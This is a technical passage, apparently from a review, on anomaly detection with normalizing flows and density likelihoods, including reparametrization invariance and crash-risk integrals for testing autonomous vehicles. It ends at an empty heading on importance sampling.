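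Ren and colleagues trained their background model on corrupted familiar data, so Bomatter and colleagues overstate the requirement when they object that the method needs a background model trained on unfamiliar data. Ren and colleagues did use unfamiliar data, separate from the test data, to choose the corruption rate. For the test on house numbers, for example, they used greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They report that simulated unfamiliar data can also be used for this.

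The choice of corruption rate matters a lot. Kim and Yoon fixed it at 20% for all pairs. The ratio still helped models trained on CIFAR-10 detect house numbers, raising the AUROC to about 0.85 with both flows. But for Glow trained on house numbers and tested on photographs, the ratio reduced the AUROC from the raw likelihood's 0.992 to 0.108, reversing a ranking that had been nearly perfect. With ResFlow, the AUROC for the same pair stayed high, at 0.964. Better tuning might have prevented this reversal with Glow, but tuning requires some idea of what the unfamiliar data will be.

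It is also unclear what would count as background in traffic, since none of the four numbers that de Gelder and colleagues use to describe a cut-in is obviously irrelevant.

### Subtracting the compressed size

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, attributed the reversal to image complexity. They took images of random noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single flat colour. The log-likelihood under a model of CIFAR-10 rose as the images became simpler. They measured the complexity of real images by their file size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood was below −0.9. File size alone would therefore detect unfamiliar images about as well as the likelihood does.

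Their remedy is to subtract it:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Here L(x) is the compressed size, with both terms in bits per dimension, and a high S marks an unfamiliar input. The score is another likelihood ratio, because a compressor that stores an image in n bits acts like a model that assigns it a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. PNG or a similar program can therefore serve as the background model without training or tuning. If the generative model encodes an image in far fewer bits than the compressor, it has presumably learned something specific to that kind of image.

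With Glow and the FLIF compressor, the corrected score raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. For CIFAR-100 photographs, the AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736, but it was only 0.535 with an autoregressive model. The corrected score also had an AUROC of 0.618 on held-out photographs from CIFAR-10 itself, where a good detector should be at 0.5, so it may partly reflect whether the model has seen an image before.

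Bomatter and colleagues reran the method with PNG as the compressor and got an AUROC of 0.782 on house numbers. When they trained the model on faces, the AUROC fell to 0.224 against CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.077 against house numbers, which is worse than the raw likelihood's 0.179. An AUROC of 0.077 means that in 92% of comparisons the face model saved more bits relative to PNG on a house number than on a face, whereas the correction relies on the model saving more on a face.

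Kim and Yoon didn't see this collapse. Their face models, also corrected with PNG, scored between 0.57 and 0.97 on the same two tests. The compressor was the same, which leaves the flows and the image preparation as possible explanations. A user can't tell from the familiar data alone which result to expect. Trajectories present a more basic obstacle because they have no standard compressor equivalent to PNG.

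### An ensemble that disagrees

Choi and colleagues trained five copies of a model from different random starting points. The copies should agree where the data pin them down and disagree elsewhere, so the researchers penalized disagreement:

WAIC(x) = E[log p(x)] − Var[log p(x)]

The Watanabe–Akaike information criterion is computed from the mean and variance over the five models, and a low value marks an unfamiliar input. In telling CIFAR-10 images apart from images of house numbers, it raised the AUROC from 0.075 to 1.

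Choi and colleagues found WAIC's success on house numbers puzzling and published it as an observation that needed an explanation. In their toy experiment with Gaussians, WAIC was highest at the centre, just like the likelihood, so it should have missed unfamiliar inputs that a flow maps close to the centre, such as house numbers.

Other researchers had trouble getting the same result. Nalisnick and colleagues could not replicate it in 2019. Ren and colleagues got 0.221 with five models trained on images of clothing and tested on digits, and Bomatter and colleagues got 0.332 on house numbers. The models in Bomatter and colleagues' ensemble disagreed about as much on photographs as on house numbers. The researchers suspect that flow matching produces more consistent likelihoods than Glow does.

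Such differences between models matter a great deal because the formula subtracts squared nats from nats. In the averages that Nalisnick and colleagues measured in 2018, house numbers lead photographs by about 2,290 nats. If the five models agreed closely on photographs, a standard deviation of 48 nats on house numbers would cancel that lead, while one of 30 nats would remove only 39% of it. Both deviations are less than 1% of an image's log-likelihood. Whether the method works may therefore depend on small inconsistencies in training, and an ensemble of more consistent models would be a worse detector.

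### Regret, densities of statistics, and local dimension

Bomatter and colleagues also describe likelihood regret, a proposal by Xiao and colleagues, though they didn't test it. It fine-tunes the model on the single input in question and measures the improvement:

R(x) = log p_x(x) − log p(x)

where p_x is the fine-tuned model. A familiar input should leave little to gain, so a large R marks an unfamiliar one. This is again a likelihood ratio, and it needs no outside data for the background, but it does need a round of optimization for every input. That would be expensive for a fleet with millions of recordings.

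Density of states estimation (DoSE), by Morningstar and colleagues, replaces the likelihood with several statistics. For a flow, these are the log-likelihood, the log-density of the noise to which the input maps, and the change in volume along the way. The method fits a separate one-dimensional density qₖ to each statistic Tₖ on the training data and adds up the results:

DoSE(x) = Σ log qₖ(Tₖ(x))

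DoSE gives an input a low score if any of its statistics is unusually high or low. One of these statistics, the log-likelihood, is the sum of the other two, so the method has only two independent pieces of information about each input. In the 2026 rerun, DoSE improved only slightly on typicality, with 0.802 on house numbers and 0.432 on faces for the model trained on CIFAR-10.

Kamkari and colleagues proposed pairing the likelihood with the local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the model's data vary near a point. A region can have a very high density but almost no probability if it is extremely thin. A high likelihood with a low local dimension would therefore be a sign of an unfamiliar input, which could be missed using the likelihood alone. Estimating the dimension requires the full Jacobian of the flow, and Bomatter and colleagues left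 the method out because this takes too much computation for modern image models. For an image of 3,072 values, the matrix has more than nine million entries. Deep-Flow's trajectories have only twelve coefficients, so the matrix would have 144 entries, and the amount of computation would be no reason to avoid the method.

### Signal in the Noise

Bomatter and colleagues' own method, Signal in the Noise, uses the noise vector that the flow computes from an image instead of the likelihood. If the flow is well trained and the image is familiar, the vector's 3,072 values should look like independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Standard statistical tests can check whether they do.

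To score an image, the method first solves the flow's differential equation backwards to find the noise vector z. It then computes the Anderson–Darling statistic, which sorts the D values of z and compares their distribution with the bell curve:

S_AD = −D − Σ ((2i − 1)/D) · [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))]

Here z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value and Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard Gaussian. The statistic is large if the values have the wrong mean, variance or shape.

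A vector could pass this test even if its values were arranged in a regular pattern, so there is a second statistic for independence. The method takes the power spectrum of z, which measures how strongly each frequency is present, and divides its standard deviation by its mean:

S_CV = σ_spectrum / μ_spectrum

The ratio is about 1 for pure noise. A repeating pattern concentrates power in a few frequencies, which raises the ratio. Some house-number images produced noise with a visible checkerboard pattern.

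The two statistics have different scales, so the method converts each into a percentile among held-out familiar images and keeps the larger percentile. An image that is unusual on either statistic therefore gets a high score.

The last step is to calibrate the false-alarm rate. Taking the larger of two percentiles distorts the scale, because an ordinary image has two chances to look unusual. The researchers therefore split the held-out familiar images in half. They use one half to compute the two percentiles and the other to estimate the distribution of the combined score. To accept false alarms on a share α of familiar images, they flag scores in the top α of that distribution. This calibration needs no unfamiliar data and holds even if the flow is imperfect, although an imperfect flow may miss more unfamiliar images.

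Bomatter and colleagues prove that the true false-alarm rate stays close to α. With n calibration images and a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is at most

α + 4√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n)

This guarantee is fairly loose at realistic sample sizes. With the 5,000 images held out for CIFAR-10, a target of 5% and 95% confidence, the bound is about 20%. Reducing the gap between target and bound to one percentage point would take about a million images. The measured rates were much closer to the targets than the bound guarantees. No comparable guarantee exists for misses, which depend on what the unfamiliar inputs are.

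### The 2026 comparison

Bomatter and colleagues trained one flow on each of three image sets and tested it on the other two. They trained four more flows per set to compute WAIC.

| Trained on | Tested against | Raw likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Compression | WAIC | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.946 |
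| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.736 | 0.996 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.910 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.986 |

The raw likelihood averages 0.58 over the six pairs, while the compression correction and WAIC both average 0.55. These two corrections raised the score on the well-known failure but lowered it by more in total on the other pairs. Typicality averages 0.75, DoSE 0.78 and Signal in the Noise 0.92.

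Signal in the Noise is clearly the best of these, but its score of 0.671 for CIFAR-10 against faces is weak. People can easily tell a celebrity's face from a truck or a frog, yet the detector ranks the pair wrongly about one time in three. The score may be low partly because Bomatter and colleagues made the comparison fair by shrinking the larger images to match the smaller ones. Enlarging the smaller images instead makes them blurry, and a detector can pick up the blur without learning anything about the images' content. An earlier method by Heng and colleagues scored 0.999 on CIFAR-10 against faces when the researchers enlarged the smaller images and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones.

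The model of CIFAR-10 was also tested on 19 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur, noise, snow and heavy compression. The average AUROC was 0.59 for raw likelihood, 0.69 for typicality, 0.78 for DoSE and 0.85 for Signal in the Noise. Raw likelihood detected added noise perfectly, but scored only 0.19 for reduced contrast and 0.20 for Gaussian blur, because images with less detail score as more normal. Signal in the Noise scored 0.90 for motion blur, 0.96 for snow and 0.97 for heavy compression. Its two lowest results were 0.60 for reduced contrast and 0.64 for fog, which are among the conditions that matter most for a car with cameras.

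The Anderson–Darling test makes its worst mistakes on images with large areas of plain background. The flow fails to turn these areas into proper noise, so they stay visible in the latent variable z, even for ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10. The test therefore flags familiar images because the model fits them badly. The researchers suspect that the network's architecture causes the poor fit.

The method can miss an unfamiliar image if the flow maps it to an ordinary noise vector. The flow maps the whole distribution of familiar images to the Gaussian, so a different distribution can't also come out as exactly Gaussian, but this guarantee doesn't extend to single images.

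The method also needs many dimensions. With an image's 3,072 values, noise with 10% too much variance is about four standard deviations above the value expected by chance, but with Deep-Flow's twelve coefficients it is only a quarter of one standard deviation above. The power spectrum also has little meaning for these coefficients, because they have no natural order like that of neighbouring pixels. The best correction for images is therefore of little use for a compressed trajectory, and even less for a cut-in with four parameters.

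### Adding noise to unfamiliar inputs

Kim and Yoon keep the likelihood as the score but add noise to the input. They observe that simple images, whose distribution has low entropy, tend to get high likelihoods. Adding random noise raises the entropy. They added faint Gaussian noise to images of house numbers but not to the CIFAR-10 photographs. Glow's AUROC was already close to 1 at a standard deviation of about 0.01, or two and a half grey levels out of 256.

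That experiment cheats, since it uses the knowledge of which images are unfamiliar. To do without this knowledge, their method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), estimates it. A network trained to classify ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, turns every training image into a list of features, and SPEM stores these. For a new image x, it finds the largest cosine similarity λ to any stored list, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. It then adds noise in proportion to the dissimilarity:

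x′ = x + ε, with ε ~ N(0, ((1 − λ)α)² I)

With α = 0.4, an image with a similarity of 0.95 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, and one with a similarity of 0.8 gets 0.08. The score is the likelihood of x′.

For a ResFlow model trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raises the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.992 on house numbers and from 0.635 to 0.983 on faces. The lowest corrected AUROC across ten pairs of image sets is 0.921.

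Kim and Yoon then gave the flow only the noise, at a strength set by λ, and no image. The AUROC on house numbers was 0.994, slightly higher than with the image. They conclude that entropy, rather than what an image shows, mostly determines how a flow ranks inputs.

The noise-only variant's results evidently come from the similarity measure, λ. In that variant, the flow's only information about the image is the strength of the noise, which is a simple function of λ. The likelihood is therefore a complicated and partly random way of recovering λ. In Kim and Yoon's results, λ alone, without any flow, equals or beats the noise-only variant on all ten pairs, scoring 0.995 on house numbers.

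The SPEM paper doesn't claim that SPEM beats similarity, and it reports a search for cases where the likelihood adds something. One test replaced the similarity measure, λ, with random numbers that were slightly higher for familiar images and had an AUROC of about 0.76 on their own. With ResFlow trained on house numbers, SPEM scored between 0.78 and 0.82 on three pairs of datasets, so the likelihood did contribute. But the raw likelihood alone had an AUROC of at least 0.995 on those pairs, and combining it with a poor similarity measure lost most of that performance. On 15 kinds of corrupted handwritten digits, the AUROCs of SPEM and λ alone never differed by more than about 0.02.

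A tester with a good similarity measure might therefore do better to use it directly. The Waymo team also relied on learned features in its search for rare vehicles, but it fitted a density to them.

### What the corrections share

Bishop's density threshold assumes that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely everywhere. Each correction replaces this with a different assumption. The background model assumes that unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar data with the meaningful patterns scrambled. The compression score assumes that PNG compresses them well compared with the generative model. Typicality and DoSE assume that they have unusual summary statistics, WAIC assumes that separately trained networks disagree about them, and likelihood regret assumes that fine-tuning greatly raises their likelihood. Local dimension assumes that they lie in thin regions of high density. Signal in the Noise assumes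 that they leave a pattern or a misshapen distribution in the noise, and SPEM assumes that they differ in features that help classify everyday photographs.

Nobody can confirm any of these assumptions from the familiar data, so the same correction can score 0.95 on one pair of image sets and 0.08 on another. This is also why published results have held up poorly. The designers of these methods knew that images of house numbers were the hard case and could look for an assumption that fitted those images.

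Nobody has a traffic equivalent of the house numbers, so the assumption has to come from another source. Suppose that most cut-ins happen at gaps of around 30 metres. A cut-in at 150 metres is then much less similar to the usual case than one at two metres if similarity is measured by the difference in metres. The order reverses if it is measured by the ratio of the gaps, because two metres is 15 times shorter than usual and 150 metres is five times longer. A tester who chooses the ratio because short gaps cause collisions is using knowledge about danger that the density model does not contain.

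## The view that density alone cannot define an anomaly

An engineer can record a car's time to collision as 2 seconds or as its inverse, 0.5 per second. Each number can be calculated from the other, so whether the situation was abnormal shouldn't depend on which one was recorded. Le Lan and Dinh propose the general principle that, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit them, an anomaly detector's classification should be "invariant to any continuous invertible reparametrization".

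Le Lan and Dinh argue by analogy with classification. The label "dog" describes the animal in a photograph, so it stays the same however the photograph is encoded. Researchers have trained classifiers on bitmaps, JPEG codes and even encrypted images using the same labels. If c is a perfect classifier for bitmaps and f is an invertible re-encoding, then c(f⁻¹(z)) is a perfect classifier for the re-encoded images z. Le Lan and Dinh think the label "anomaly" should not depend on the encoding either. They apply this principle only to the case of unlimited data because, with limited data, a good choice of coordinates helps any method learn.

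### The same recordings on three scales

Density violates the principle because a change of coordinates changes volumes. If z = f(x), then

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) · |det ∂f/∂x|⁻¹

Suppose that in a large set of recordings the time to collision, τ, has a density of 0.01 per second at 2 seconds and 0.002 per second at 20 seconds. The 20-second case then looks five times as rare. If the engineer stores 1/τ instead, the derivative has size 1/τ², so the change-of-variables formula multiplies each density by τ². This gives 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 for the 2-second case and 0.002 × 400 = 0.8 for the 20-second case, so the 2-second case now looks 20 times as rare. If the engineer stores the logarithm of τ, the formula multiplies each density by τ.

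| Scale | Density at 2 s | Density at 20 s | Case that looks rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.01 | 0.002 | 20 s, by a factor of 5 |
| Logarithm of time to collision | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2 s, by a factor of 2 |
| Inverse time to collision | 0.04 | 0.8 | 2 s, by a factor of 20 |

These densities are exact by assumption, so more data or a better model wouldn't settle which case is rarer. Each scale also has an advantage. Seconds are easy to read, logarithms suit positive quantities that vary widely, and the inverse falls smoothly to zero as the closing speed approaches zero, whereas the time to collision itself goes to infinity.

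A linear change of coordinates, however, multiplies every density by the same factor and so preserves the ranking (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022, in the particle physics paper *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*). Switching from metres to feet therefore doesn't change the ranking, and neither does dividing each of Deep-Flow's coefficients by its standard deviation.

In many dimensions, the factors from a non-linear change of coordinates multiply. For example, each step of an eight-second, 80-step trajectory can be stored as a distance and a heading instead of a forward and a sideways displacement. This change multiplies the density by the length of every step. A car at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres per step, and one at 3 metres per second covers 0.3, so the change raises the fast car's log-density relative to the slow car's by 80 × ln 10, or 184 nats.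 That is more than the 110 nats between Deep-Flow's two peaks, although Deep-Flow compresses its trajectories, so its own scores would shift by a different amount.

### How far a relabelling can go

Le Lan and Dinh prove that invertible changes can do almost anything to a density. For a start, they can make it uniform. In one dimension, it is enough to replace each value with its percentile. If 3% of recordings have a time to collision below 2 seconds, the 2-second case becomes 0.03, and the percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original distribution looked like. In several dimensions, a construction called the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement does this one coordinate at a time:

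z_d = P(X_d ≤ x_d | x₁, …, x_{d−1})

For cut-ins, a change of variables could replace the gap with its percentile among all cut-ins, then the speed with its percentile among cut-ins with that gap, and so on for the remaining variables. This works for any density that is positive throughout a convex region (one without holes or dents). The density of the new variables is 1 everywhere, so a density threshold can't distinguish one cut-in from another. The typicality test passes every input, because every log-density equals the average.

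An invertible change can also turn almost any score into the density. Choose a continuous function s(x) that always stays above some positive number. Leave every coordinate except the last one alone, and replace the last one with

z_D = ∫₀^{x_D} p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt

This stretches the space around x by a factor of p(x)/s(x). Dividing the old density p(x) by that factor leaves s(x).

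Le Lan and Dinh use this result to make a detector completely wrong. They take a ball of normal inputs with a total probability α below one half, and set s to 0.1 inside the ball and 1 outside. A density threshold then flags the ball and passes every true anomaly. The typicality test on single inputs fails in the same way. With α = 0.05, the average log-density is about −0.12 nats, which is close to the 0 outside the ball and far from the −2.3 inside it. Le Lan and Dinh warn that someone could manipulate a detector this way without touching the trained model. The same method could instead give the true anomalies a low density, but only if someone already knew where to put the low scores.

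Fixing the shape of the distribution in advance doesn't help, although a normalizing flow does this when it maps data to a standard Gaussian. In two or more dimensions, for any two points a and b inside the region, there is a continuous invertible f such that

p_{f(X)} = p_X, with p_X(f(a)) = p_X(b) and p_X(f(b)) = p_X(a)

The two points exchange densities while the overall distribution stays the same. To build f, Le Lan and Dinh first make the distribution uniform and stretch the space until a ball centred midway between a and b fits inside it. They then rotate the contents of the ball. Points as far from the centre as a and b make a half turn, which swaps a and b, and the angle of rotation shrinks to zero at the ball's surface. The rotation preserves volume, so the uniform distribution stays uniform, and reversing the first steps restores the original distribution.

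Two flows can therefore both fit the same cut-ins perfectly, while one maps a particular cut-in to the centre of the Gaussian and the other maps it far out. Both assign it the same likelihood in the original coordinates, but a detector that uses the density of the noise would classify it as normal under the first flow and anomalous under the second. These results do not require thousands of dimensions, so they also apply to a cut-in described by four numbers.

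### White pixels and dark grey ones

Le Lan and Dinh also give an example using ordinary colour values. They generated 15,625 pixels, nearly all black or close to it, with red, green and blue values spread evenly between 0 and 10. About one pixel in 1,001 is white, with all three values between 255 and 256. (The paper prints this share as 1001⁻³, but the densities it reports require 1/1001.) One in 10,000 is dark grey, with values between 10 and 11. A viewer would see white specks on a black picture and call them the anomalies.

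The white pixels occupy a cube with a volume of 1 and the black pixels a cube with a volume of 1,000. The black pixels are 1,000 times as common but are spread over 1,000 times the volume, so both colours have a density of about 0.001. The dark grey pixels have a density of 0.0001. A threshold between 0.0001 and 0.001 flags the grey pixels, which a viewer could hardly tell from black, and passes the white pixels as no less normal than the black ones.

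The threshold correctly identifies grey as the rarest colour, since the picture should contain about 16 white pixels and only one or two grey ones. White stands out because it is far from all the other colours, and density at a point doesn't measure that distance. The equal scores for black and white are harder to defend, because black fills the picture and white makes up a thousandth of it.

### What survives a change of coordinates

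The probability of a chosen set of situations is the same in all coordinates. In the traffic example, times to collision between 1.9 and 2.1 seconds have a probability of about 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, which is the width of the interval times the density. On the inverse scale, the same recordings lie between 0.476 and 0.526 per second, and their probability is again about 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002.

But someone has to choose the sets. If the tester uses bands that extend 0.1 seconds either side of each value, the 2-second case is five times as probable as the 20-second case. If the bands extend 10% either side, the 2-second case is half as probable, at 0.004 against 0.008.

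Categories raise the same difficulty. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of every breed will usually make a dog look 100 times as anomalous as a cat. This comparison is useless to someone who wants to detect other animals and needs only the categories "dog" and "cat". The right grouping depends on what the user means by an anomaly, and Li and colleagues warn that it may be hard to specify even when the user knows what they mean.

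Proponents of this view object to typicality on similar grounds, because the distribution itself does not determine which quantity a typicality test should measure. The centre of a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian is atypical if the test measures distance from the centre, but typical if it measures the average of the coordinates. The point with every coordinate equal to 1 is at the usual distance from the centre, but its average is more than 30 standard deviations from the expected value.

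A ratio of two densities also survives a change of coordinates, because the change multiplies both by the same factor:

p_Z(z) / q_Z(z) = p_X(x) / q_X(x)

Suppose the density p is 0.01 at 2 seconds and 0.002 at 20 seconds, and the background density q is 0.02 and 0.001 at the same points. The ratios p/q are 0.5 and 2, so the 2-second case is more anomalous. If the time is replaced by its inverse, p becomes 0.04 and 0.8 and q becomes 0.08 and 0.4, but the ratios do not change.

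Kasieczka and colleagues used simulated data to test how the choice of coordinates affects anomaly detection. They drew ordinary events from a Gaussian centred on 0 and the signal, the events they hoped to find, from one centred on 1. A normalizing flow that scored events by density did reasonably well in the original coordinates. It failed when the researchers replaced the values with percentiles, and a second, less natural change of coordinates made it systematically discard the signal. They also trained a classifier to separate ordinary events from a mixture that was 10% signal, which amounts to estimating a density ratio. The classifier performed equally well in all three coordinate systems.

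A ratio still requires a guess about how anomalies are distributed, and so does Bishop's density threshold, which assumes they are uniform. The effect of assuming uniformity depends on the scale. If q is uniform between 1 and 50 seconds, 2% of anomalies fall below two seconds. If q is uniform on the inverse scale, between 0 and 1 per second, half of them do. An engineer who switches scales and applies a density threshold again changes the assumed share of near-collisions among the anomalies by a factor of about 25, perhaps without noticing.

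The method used to construct q can bring the dependence back. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) note that Ren and colleagues corrupt their training images with pixel values drawn from a uniform distribution, and which distribution is uniform depends on the colour scale. Once both densities have been constructed, their ratio is invariant, but applying the same method on another scale would produce a different q.

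Dauncey and colleagues propose a score that needs no background. A change of coordinates adds a term to the log-likelihood that doesn't contain the model's parameters θ, so the term disappears from the gradient:

∇_θ log p_Z(z) = ∇_θ log p_X(x)

The size of this gradient indicates how much a training step on the input would change the model, and the researchers expect it to be larger for unfamiliar inputs. Their detector combines the gradient sizes from each layer of the network, and it beat the typicality test for most pairs of image sets and models. It still involves a choice of coordinates, now for the parameters instead of the data, because rescaling a parameter changes the size of its gradient. Dauncey and colleagues also caution that the parameters often encode assumptions about distances between inputs.

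### Whether real coordinates are good enough

Le Lan and Dinh concede that engineers rarely design their input features to mislead a detector. Their worst cases depend on coordinates that nobody would use to describe traffic. Reviewers at ICLR, a machine learning conference, rejected their paper mainly because they didn't accept its principle, and the journal *Entropy* later published it.

In *The hidden assumptions and pitfalls of density based anomaly detection*, Abu Zaid (2022), a researcher at the German AI initiative appliedAI, agrees with the reviewers. In one example, the states of particles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except in one short interval where the density is half as high. That interval is the anomaly, and nobody knows where it is. Physicists can't measure a particle's state, but they can tell which of two particles has the higher one, so for each particle they record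 the share of others with a lower state. That share is a percentile, and percentiles are uniformly distributed wherever the interval lies, so no amount of this data can reveal where it is.

A detector that obeys the principle must classify each state the same way as its percentile. It would therefore fail even if the physicists could measure the states directly, in which case a simple density estimate would find the interval. Abu Zaid shows that in one dimension, such a detector can flag only percentiles fixed before it received any data, and therefore considers the principle far too strict.

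This is a good objection to the principle as a rule for methods that learn only from normal data, but fixing percentiles in advance is less absurd for a safety tester. Flagging the lowest 1% of times to collision selects the same recordings as flagging the highest 1% of inverse times, and those recordings are sensible to review. The tester does have to know which end of the scale is dangerous, because a program that always flagged the lowest 1% of its inputs would select the cars furthest from a collision if it were given inverse times.

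Järve and colleagues accept that density-based detection is "inherently space-dependent" and look for a suitable space. They conjecture that some change of coordinates can always make the distribution of unfamiliar inputs uniform, which their optimality proof requires. The Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement does this whenever the density of unfamiliar inputs is positive throughout a convex region. However, the rearrangement requires knowing that density, and anyone who knew it could use the density ratio directly.

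In theory, a perfect model could send any given input to almost any part of the Gaussian, but their experiments suggest that trained models are far from this worst case. When they trained a diffusion model on features of CIFAR-10 photographs, the density at the Gaussian end alone separated CIFAR-100 photographs from CIFAR-10 ones with an AUROC of 0.885, slightly better than the 0.869 of the full likelihood.

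Even standard choices of coordinates can lead to very different selections of anomalies. Kasieczka and colleagues used simulated Large Hadron Collider collisions, each with two jets, or sprays of particles. Physicists often take the logarithm of a jet's mass because masses vary so widely, and doing this for both jets multiplies the density by the product of their masses. The researchers flagged the 1% of events with the lowest density, first using the masses and then using their logarithms. The two selections overlapped by only about 20%, though errors in the fitted densities may explain part of the difference.

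Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 photographs from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness, and calculated how much the conversion changed each photograph's score. The changes ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension, a spread of 1.58. An equal change for every photograph would have preserved the ranking, but this spread is larger than the 1.07 difference between the average scores of photographs and house numbers under Nalisnick and colleagues' model. The results don't give a detector's error rate, but the shifts are large enough to change some of its verdicts.

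The reply therefore addresses the most extreme theorems but not the everyday problem. Engineers usually choose coordinates because a sensor measures them or a model fits them easily. De Gelder and colleagues, for example, could just as reasonably have divided the distance in a cut-in by the speed of the vehicle behind to get a time gap. That would multiply each density by this speed, so the density of a cut-in in front of a car travelling at 40 metres per second would rise fourfold relative to one at 10 metres per second. Justifying a preference for either version would require some claim about which cut-ins should count as abnormal.

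Kasieczka and colleagues recommend trying several coordinate systems. If the model gives exact densities, this takes little computation, because the tester can adjust the existing scores by the volume factor without retraining. A recording that ranks low in density on every commonly used scale is a better candidate for review than one that ranks low only in metres, although some invertible change of scale would make even the first recording look ordinary.

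## The view that likelihood measures exposure and danger needs its own measure

Quantitative safety assessors want to estimate how much harm a system will do in use. They multiply the harm to expect in each scenario by how often the scenario occurs, and add up the results. If p(x) is the density of scenario x and R(x) is the expected harm once x occurs, the expected risk is

Risk = ∫ R(x) p(x) dx

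A density model gives only p(x). R(x) covers both the chance of a crash and its severity, which depend on how the system reacts, so it has to come from simulation or test driving. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) count all crashes equally in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, as de Gelder and colleagues do. R(x) is then the chance of a crash in scenario x, and the integral is the crash rate.

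As with the grades in ISO 26262, a lower likelihood reduces a scenario's weight unless the harm rises to match. Three scenarios with invented numbers show the trade-off.

| Scenario | How often it occurs | Chance of a crash | Crashes per 100 million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Once in 100 km | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Rare | Once in 100,000 km | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Very rare | Once in 100 million km | 1 in 2 | 0.5 |

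The rare scenario occurs a thousandth as often as the common one and is 1,000 times as dangerous, so they contribute equally. The very rare scenario is by far the most dangerous, but it contributes only a twentieth as much as either of the others. Even if it always ended in a crash, it would contribute only a tenth as much. It could contribute as much as the others if its crashes were more severe, for example if each killed 20 times as many people.

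A tester who started with the lowest likelihoods would look at the very rare scenario first and the common one last. That order might still be sensible if the tail contained many such scenarios. Forty scenarios as rare and dangerous as the very rare one in the table would together cause as many crashes as the other two combined. The integral accounts for all of them if the model gets their total probability right.

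Aviation has worked this way since the 1980s. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, describes how engineers fit a probability model to radar tracks of aircraft that fly close to each other. They then simulate encounters drawn from the model and count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratio, an internationally accepted safety measure, is the probability of a near mid-air collision with a collision avoidance system divided by the probability without one. The probability model determines how often each encounter comes up, but an encounter counts as a failure based on the distance between the aircraft.

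Exposure also depends on the system under test. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car that has fewer cars cut in on it because it avoids lingering in other drivers' blind spots. A density fitted to human driving describes the situations human drivers meet, but an automated car that keeps longer gaps may meet fewer emergencies and more cut-ins. Liu and colleagues therefore let the tested car drive among simulated vehicles that react to it, instead of replaying recorded situations.

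The integral, like the probability of a set of scenarios, does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but the product R(x)p(x) for a single scenario does. Johansson, Sönnergaard and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-based trajectory generation and density estimation towards risk analysis of autonomous vehicles*, fitted a flow to about 15,000 cut-in trajectories and coloured each generated trajectory by its severity times its likelihood. Their severity score is 1 for a collision and decreases as the closest distance between the cars increases.

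Such a colouring can change with the scale used to record a variable. In the earlier example, cases with a time to collision of 2 and 20 seconds had densities of 0.01 and 0.002. Suppose a crash is ten times as likely from the 2-second case. By the product R(x)p(x), that case is then 50 times as risky as the 20-second case. If the engineer records the inverse time instead, it is half as risky. Assessors can compare the risk of whole ranges of scenarios, but to rank single scenarios by R(x)p(x) they need to justify their choice of coordinates, as they do when ranking by p(x).

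### The cost of plain simulation

The simplest way to estimate the integral is to draw scenarios from p(x), simulate the system in each, and count the crashes. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, give the relative error of this estimate, meaning its standard deviation as a share of the true value:

δ = √((1 − P) / (N·P))

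Here P is the probability of a crash per scenario, N is the number of simulations, and δ is the relative error. Solving for N gives (1 − P)/(P·δ²). If P is one in a million and δ is 10%, N is about 100 million. The simulations would produce about 100 crashes, and a random count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10, which is a 10% error.

Since δ is a standard deviation, about a third of such estimates would still be off by more than 10%. Getting within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 384 million simulations. If each scenario lasts ten seconds and the simulator runs in real time, even 100 million simulations take more than 30 years on one computer.

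Testers could save time by choosing dangerous scenarios by hand, but their results would no longer give the crash rate on the road. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator, makes this objection to predefined test scenarios, because they don't occur in the same proportions as in real traffic. If testers simulated the three scenarios in the table equally often, 17% of the runs would include a crash. About 98% of those crashes would come from the very rare scenario, which causes only about 2% of crashes on the road.

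### Importance sampling

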